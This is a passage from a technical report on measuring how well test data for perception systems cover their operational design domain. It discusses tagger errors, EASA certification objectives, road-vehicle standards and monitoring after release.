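For an object detector, the natural measure of a list is the share of labelled objects that fit one of its entries. Bosch's domain model has pedestrians, joggers and cyclists, so a person on an electric scooter would lower its share. The tester should put such objects in a separate category, not the nearest existing one. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) do something similar with training data for route planning in *What Did I Learn?*. They search each scene for nine patterns, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing, and label the scene "unknown" if none fits.

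Full coverage of both types would still miss conditions that are in neither the list nor the recordings. De Gelder and colleagues also point out that a vehicle has to cope with the conditions it meets, which may differ from those in its ODD.

### When the tags are wrong

The calculations so far have assumed that the tags are correct. Few datasets include detailed records of conditions, so developers increasingly use programs to tag the images. Even a good program's tags for rare conditions are usually wrong.

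Suppose a condition occurs in 0.5% of images. A tagger has 95% sensitivity, meaning it tags 95% of the images that show the condition, and 98% specificity, meaning it correctly leaves 98% of the others untagged. For 10,000 images the expected numbers are:

| | Tagged | Not tagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition present | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Condition absent | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 246.5 | 9,753.5 | 10,000 |

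Only 47.5 of the 246.5 tagged images, or 19%, show the condition. Specificity would have to be about 99.95% for 90% of the tags to be correct.

A condition can therefore look covered when it is not. If a test set of 1,000 images contains no examples of the condition, the tagger will still mark about 20, enough to satisfy any rule that requires a single image, and many quotas. Subtracting the expected false tags helps only if the tester knows the specificity very precisely. In the table, 2.47% of images carry the tag, but a tagger with 97.5% specificity would tag 2.5% of images even if none showed the condition.

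The tagger is still a good search tool. A person who checks the 247 tagged images will find nearly all the examples without looking at the other 9,753. Collecting the 59 images needed to expose a 5% miss rate would mean checking about 306 tagged images from a pool of about 12,400, which would take perhaps an afternoon.

### Finding weak slices with faulty tags

Wrong tags also hide failures. Suppose the tagger in the table labels pedestrians, and a detector misses 60% of those with the condition and 2% of the rest. The miss rate among tagged pedestrians is only 13%, because four in five of them don't have the condition.

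Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, correct for this. They use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to tag each pedestrian, and a search program to find combinations of tags with high error rates. Let $e_1$ be the miss rate among tagged pedestrians and $e_0$ the rate among untagged ones. Let $q$ be the share of tagged pedestrians who have the condition and $r$ the share of untagged ones who don't. Then

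$$\text{true miss rate}\approx\frac{r\,e_1-(1-q)\,e_0}{q+r-1}.$$

In the example, $e_1$ is 13.2%, $e_0$ is 2.0%, $q$ is 19.3% and $r$ is 99.97%, and the formula recovers the 60%.

The group tested the method on 202,599 portraits of celebrities, for which correct tags exist. An image classifier often failed to recognise people wearing hats as people. The true error rate for women in hats was 69%. The estimate based on CLIP's tags was 38%, and the correction raised this estimate to 61%. The seven slices that the method ranked worst included the six that were actually worst.

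They then applied it to a pedestrian detector, Faster R-CNN, on street images. The detector missed about 6% of pedestrians overall but an estimated 22% in its worst slice, which contained 14% of the pedestrians. Partial occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of the weak slices. Gannamaneni and colleagues had removed small pedestrians beforehand, partly because neither CLIP nor people could tag them reliably.

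Estimating $q$ requires people to check examples, in this case 60 per tag. The results varied a lot between datasets, with "young" right for 69% of tagged pedestrians in one and 42% in another. Sixty checks are too few for a tag that is usually wrong. In the example above, estimating $q$ at 29% instead of 19% would give a corrected miss rate of 41%, and estimating it at 10% would give 114%, which is impossible. Something similar seems to have happened with a network for railway images. Its worst slice is listed with an error rate of 100%, 46 percentage points above average, but another entry implies that the average is 64%. The formula probably gave 110%, and someone then capped it at 100%.

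The correction also assumes that the tagger and the detector make unrelated mistakes. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. A dark, blurred figure, for example, is likely to be hard for both. If the tagger overlooks the people the detector misses, the tagged ones will be easier than average to detect, and the slice will look safer than it is.

The method finds weaknesses only along listed conditions. Three alternatives that group images without a list found groups with high error rates, and one of them put 64% of all the classifier's errors into a single group. But the researchers could not easily tell what the images in each group had in common. A developer could examine such groups and add a condition to the list whenever a person can work out what links the images.

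### Tagging with vision-language models

Newer taggers are vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. *M4World* (2026), a driving simulator based on generated video, uses one to record each clip's weather and time of day from the first frame, so a shower that starts later in the clip would go unrecorded.

Yoo and colleagues tested three such models on 800 northern European frames with known weather. The table gives the percentage of frames that the best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, tagged correctly.

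| Weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89 | 90 |
| Dense fog | 96 | 65 |
| Light fog | 56 | 9 |
| Clear | 75 | 21 |

A developer who used these tags to search for foggy nights would find many with dense fog but hardly any with light fog. The tagger performs worst at night, when pedestrian detectors also tend to struggle more.

Some of the errors are disagreements about what a label means. The model tagged 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow, and in 47 of those it also reported snow on the road. It may have correctly detected snow on the ground and counted it as snowy weather. The tagging instructions in *AnchorReasoning* (2026) similarly count a scene as rainy if rain is falling, the road is wet and reflective, there are puddles, or the wipers are on. Those tags would suit a tester interested in reflections, but a tester who needs raindrops on the lens could reach 100% coverage of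 "rain" using only frames with puddles and no falling rain.

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested models on a much longer list of 232 road markings, signs, weather conditions and other features, with ten images of each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 73%. The instructions mattered as much as the model, with GPT-4o rising from 40% when given a plain list of names to 73% when given detailed definitions and reasoning steps for each group of features. If a tagger recognises each of two conditions 73% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it will recognise both in only about 53% of the images that contain them, so missed tags affect pairwise coverage more than coverage of single conditions.

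Ünal and colleagues labelled only the main feature of each image, so this test could not measure false tags, which distort a coverage figure most. On a second dataset with fewer and more familiar features, 71% to 82% of the three stronger models' detections were correct. Ünal and colleagues judge the models useful for offline work with human checks, but not as the only sensor for detecting ODD limits in a moving car. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o are now old, and Qwen3-VL-8B is small, so current large models may do considerably better. These would still need checking on rare conditions, where a false-tag rate of 2% is too high.

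### Evidence that a list is good enough

Researchers could test a list directly by asking people who haven't seen it to describe 3,000 independent street scenes from across the ODD, noting anything that might make a person hard to detect. Others would then try to match each note to existing entries. If the list covers all 3,000 scenes, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the share of scenes that would need a new entry. If it doesn't, the Good-Turing estimate shows how often further scenes are likely to need one. To check for the problem of flat country and mountains, they could build the list without one city and count how many new entries that city requires.

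Many new entries in a list of conditions will make no difference to a detector, so the causes of misses are more informative than the contents of scenes. If engineers investigate 500 independent misses and find five causes that occur only once each, the chance that the next miss has a new cause is about 1%. This estimate reflects how often conditions cause misses, but not how severe the resulting accidents are. It also depends on finding the true cause of each miss, which engineers can test by changing only that condition in the image and rerunning the detector.

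The tags need a separate check. For a rare condition, people should look at every tagged image before it counts towards coverage. Finding images the tagger missed is harder. In the earlier example, only one untagged image in 3,900 shows the condition, so a random check would need about 11,700 images for a 95% chance of finding one. Checking the tags against independent records takes less work. The time and the car's position determine the height of the sun, and the car's rain sensor can reveal rain that the tagger missed. Weather archives also help, but Kroth and colleagues caution that they come from models and may not match what the car experienced.

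A list that passes these checks can still go out of date. A list written for city streets in 2016 could have passed them all without including rental electric scooters, which reached many cities over the next three years. Developers would have to repeat the counts on new recordings for as long as the detector is in use.

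## What safety standards and regulators accept coverage as showing

Even if a developer has a good list of conditions, reliable tags and a test set that covers every entry, a regulator must still decide how much this proves. Aviation engineers use code coverage only to look for omissions, while combinatorial testers regard full $t$-way coverage of ordinary software as nearly as good as testing everything. Europe's aviation regulator requires coverage but also requires other evidence.

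### EASA's objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper lists numbered objectives for developers seeking approval and methods the agency expects to accept for meeting them. Four objectives directly concern coverage of the operational design domain (ODD).

| Objective | What the developer should check |
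|---|---|
| DM-07 | whether the data are complete and representative, among other qualities |
| DM-08 | whether the test data cover the whole ODD |
| LM-16 | whether the evaluation of the trained network covered all pairs of ODD parameters |
| IMP-12 | whether the evaluation of the finished component covered them too |

EASA calls assessing completeness and representativeness a "prerequisite" for ensuring performance on unseen data. Under other objectives, the developer should measure that performance, check that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not disrupt the network, and test it in snow, in fog and outside its ODD. The developer chooses and must document the acceptable levels for these measures.

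The developer also has to provide a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the network may do in use than it did in development. One version that EASA gives is

$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $G$ is the difference between the two error rates, $N$ is the number of training images and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The number $d$ measures how many different patterns a network of this design could fit. If $d$ is one million and the developer has ten million images, the bound is about 0.55. A network that was wrong on 1% of its training images could then be wrong on 56% of images in use, so the bound is useless. Reducing it to one percentage point would take over 100 billion images.

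EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests using a large test set instead. A standard bound for a test set of $n$ images is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which gives 0.7 percentage points for 30,000 images at 95% confidence. It is valid only if the images are independent and come from the same distribution as those in use. A covering array does not meet this condition, so a developer who wants both a valid bound and coverage of all pairs has to add a random sample or reweight the results.

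To assess whether a dataset is complete, EASA suggests dividing the range of each operating parameter into intervals and counting the data points in each combination of intervals. It warns that checking a few parameters may be "too shallow" for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

Research that the agency commissioned did not find a better measure. In *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the MLEAP Consortium tested many methods for checking datasets, on tasks that included finding damage in photographs of aircraft. It identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but no method it tested could isolate any of them. All the methods required expert analysis, and none was sufficient alone.

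### What "all pairs" means

The phrase "all pairs of ODD parameters" in LM-16 could mean at least two things, pairs of parameters or pairs of their values. Bosch's domain model of a child stepping into the road has ten parameters, which form 45 pairs, but their values form 321 pairs. Under the first reading, a developer could cover time of day and rain by reporting results for the two together, without testing on a rainy night. Combinatorial testers would count pairs of values, which is the more useful reading for safety.

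Even on that reading, the developer can choose how many classes to divide distance and brightness into, because EASA does not specify a number in these objectives. Two classes each would give four pairs to test, while ten each would give 100. EASA does not specify the number of images per pair either, so a single image of each could satisfy the wording. If the detector misses 5% of objects under the conditions in a pair, it takes 59 independent images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

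Developers had less choice under DO-178B, because the program determined the list of items to cover. For a learned system, the developer writes the list, so two developers with the same detector and the same images could report different coverage.

### Requiring every bin to be filled

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have turned DM-08 into a test that a dataset either passes or fails. Stefani and colleagues propose the following procedure:

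1. Group related parameters where possible. For example, the type and intensity of precipitation can become one parameter.
2. Work out how the parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow from physics, while developers have to estimate others from data.
3. Remove combinations that are physically impossible or not critical. Unlikely combinations stay in unless the certification authority agrees to drop them.
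4. Divide each range into bins, with narrower bins where the parameter matters more for safety.
5. List the empty combinations, create scenarios to fill them, and repeat until none is left.

They tried this on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its four flight parameters and its previous advice, which can take nine values, form over 55 million combinations.

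| Step | Combinations left |
|---|---|
| All five parameters | 55,296,000 |
| Use a single bin for the previous advice and for the other aircraft's climb rate | 192,000 |
| Remove altitude differences too large to close in time | about 153,000 |
| Remove cases where the aircraft are moving apart vertically | 76,416 |

The last two steps give the reported reduction of about 60%. Stefani and colleagues calculate the largest altitude difference that matters, in feet, from the seconds $\tau$ left until the aircraft are closest:

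$$h_{\max}(\tau)=\min\left(1500,\ 100+\frac{3200\,\tau}{60}\right)$$

Here the aircraft can climb or descend at most 3,200 feet per minute, and a vertical gap of 100 feet or less counts as a near-collision. With six seconds left, the aircraft can move at most 320 feet vertically, so the developer doesn't need data for gaps larger than 420 feet. This is a sound reason to drop a combination because it is based on the aircraft's physical limits.

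The other reductions are harder to defend. About two thirds of the 60% comes from removing aircraft that are moving apart, which Stefani and colleagues regard as non-critical. But the system is meant to change how the aircraft moves, and wrong advice could send it back towards the other one. At full rate, the aircraft would cover 1,600 feet in 30 seconds. The rule on diverging aircraft, unlike the altitude rule, does not allow for such a manoeuvre.

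The single bins accounted for by far the largest reduction. The ODD includes other aircraft that climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, but the other aircraft in the simulated scenarios always flew level. A dataset could therefore reach 100% coverage without including any encounter with a climbing or descending aircraft.

The existing dataset had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 required combinations, or 2.6%. Before the last two reductions, it covered 6,455 of 192,000, or 3.4%. The scenarios came from earlier projects that had not aimed for coverage. The useful result is the list of 74,415 combinations that still need data.

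Applying the method to a camera would take more work. Stefani and colleagues exclude purely categorical parameters, such as clothing type, unless the developer can order the values meaningfully. A simulated flight covers many combinations as the aircraft approach each other, but a photograph usually shows only one, so covering Bosch's model would take at least 9,216 images.

Stefani and colleagues call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it. They add that covering the inputs does not ensure even coverage of the network's internal activity, and that the two kinds of coverage are complementary.

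### Which aviation texts bind

EASA describes its concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, and DM-08 calls for the "necessary level" of completeness without defining it. Stefani and colleagues therefore overstate the concept paper's status when they write that current guidelines from the regulator mandate complete coverage of the ODD. But the agency can refer to the concept paper in an individual certification project, so it may affect a developer before any general rule does.

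In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the first one's general framework to individual areas of aviation.

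The agency also released a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations where there may be no human user present. Neither the draft nor the November proposal had become binding by September.

### Road vehicles

Most standards for automated driving are voluntary. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but cannot recognise a pedestrian in fog. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer tries to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and has to define an acceptable level of remaining risk. Covering a list of scenarios helps mainly with the known ones.

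UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, but does not set a passing score for safety. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including the datasets used to develop it. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm describe existing standards as high-level guidance. They therefore try to turn the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800 into measurable requirements that a developer can trace back to a safety goal. Developers typically specify requirements such as the minimum number of different traffic lights in a dataset, or how much of the data should come from each country.

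The numbers in binding rules concern what the vehicle does. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. Countries that apply it require manufacturers to show, among other things, that the car avoids a pedestrian who is in plain view and crosses at no more than 5 km/h. This test has a clear pass rule, but it represents only one type of scenario and does not include a child half hidden behind a van.

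The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria and gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative figure. By the $3/n$ rule, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this figure would take 30 million hours without a death, or 1.5 billion kilometres at 50 km/h. Abbaspour and colleagues attribute more than 100 million autonomous miles to Waymo, the robotaxi company, which is about a tenth of this distance. A manufacturer with a new vehicle has no such record, so its case must rely mostly on tests, simulation and analysis.

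### How companies decide that they have tested enough

Companies that test automated vehicles do not have an agreed stopping rule either. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. The practitioners used several kinds of evidence to decide whether to move on, including scenario coverage, collisions, success rates, human interventions and certification test results. None described an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient.

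Two of the nine said they relied partly on engineering experience when the boundary between enough and too little testing was unclear, and two others said that time and resources also affected how much they tested. An engineer in Britain described releasing a system in stages, each with a mileage target. A Swedish system analyst used structured safety arguments but still found it difficult to say what counts as "safe enough".

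The interviews also suggest that coverage measured early in development may not apply to the finished product. Developers often compress a network before installing it in a car, because the car's computer has limited memory and speed, and the compressed version may behave differently. EASA's IMP-12 calls for measuring performance across all pairs again once the component is complete. The same images can be used for both checks, so the second takes much less work than collecting the images did.

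Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine practitioners through existing contacts, and relied on what all nine told them without inspecting the companies' records. The practitioners were also talking about whole driving systems. Even so, their companies included several large vehicle makers, which would probably know of a standard method if one existed.

Public descriptions of coverage can be more confident. Bonny and colleagues at Nuro subtitled their account of scenario coverage "Validation of Our Operational Design Domain". Coverage can show that tests match the description of an operational design domain, but validating a vehicle for that domain also requires evidence that it drives safely there.

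### Coverage within a safety argument

A safety argument starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. Suppose a developer claims that a detector misses fewer than 5% of clearly visible pedestrians within 30 metres, both overall and in every listed pair of conditions. The argument could have five parts.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The list includes the conditions that matter | fresh descriptions of street scenes; causes of known misses |
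| The test set contains every listed pair | coverage, with tags that people have checked |
| The detector meets the limit for each pair | enough independent pedestrians in each |
| The detector meets the limit overall | a random sample in the proportions expected in use |
| Conditions in use still match the tests | monitoring after release |

Coverage is direct evidence only for the second claim. It is calculated by counting images, without using the detector's output, so a detector that never reported anyone would score 100% on a complete test set. This is why LM-16 calls for an evaluation of performance across all pairs, not just for data that contain them.

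For the third claim, the developer needs a pass rule for each pair. A rule of no misses in 59 pedestrians would be too strict, because a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would fail it 45% of the time. With 300 independent pedestrians, the developer can allow up to eight misses and still have 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. A detector with a 1% miss rate would then pass on any one pair more than 99% of the time. It might still fail on one or two of Bosch's 321 pairs by chance, so the developer should decide in advance when to collect more images for a pair that fails.

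Results for each pair also allow a limited release. If the detector meets the limit by day but not at night, the developer can restrict the ODD to daytime, provided the car can reliably detect when it is getting dark. Song and colleagues list a restricted ODD as one possible outcome of a release decision, alongside more testing or a redesign.

The fourth claim needs its own sample because the pairs overlap and occur at very different rates in use. Even then, a 5% miss rate is far from one death per ten million hours, so the developer has to argue that the car will usually find the person in a later image, or with radar or another sensor, in time to brake. That argument fails if the misses occur in consecutive frames, or if darkness or heavy rain affects several sensors at once.

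### Monitoring after release

Monitoring supports the fifth claim and can reveal mistakes in the other four. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask how a company detects declining performance and changes in the data once a system is in use. For a pedestrian detector, the simplest check is to compare the conditions vehicles record with those the developer assumed. If they differ, the estimated miss rate may be wrong even if the detector has not changed.

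Misses are harder to count in use because nobody labels the images. A car can instead record warning signs, such as a pedestrian whom the camera first detects at close range after another sensor has found them. If tests suggest that this should happen once in 1,000 encounters, the developer would expect ten cases in 10,000 encounters and could investigate if there were 16 or more. This rule would give a false alarm about 5% of the time and detect a doubling of the rate about 84% of the time. It would not count pedestrians whom every sensor missed, and it can raise an alarm only after people have faced the higher risk.

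Large fleets produce far more of this evidence than any test programme. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Waymo uses a separate model to flag poor driving in its records, then uses these cases in a simulator for further training. Flagged cases can also reveal conditions missing from a developer's list.

Under its 2024 concept paper, EASA does not accept systems that keep learning while in use, so a developer who fixes the detector has to train and check a new version. EASA also warns that going back to change the data or the training may invalidate the test set. If the developer has used the failures in a test set to improve the detector, a better score on the same images may show only that the detector has learned those images. The developer can reuse the list of conditions, with any additions, but may need new images to cover it.
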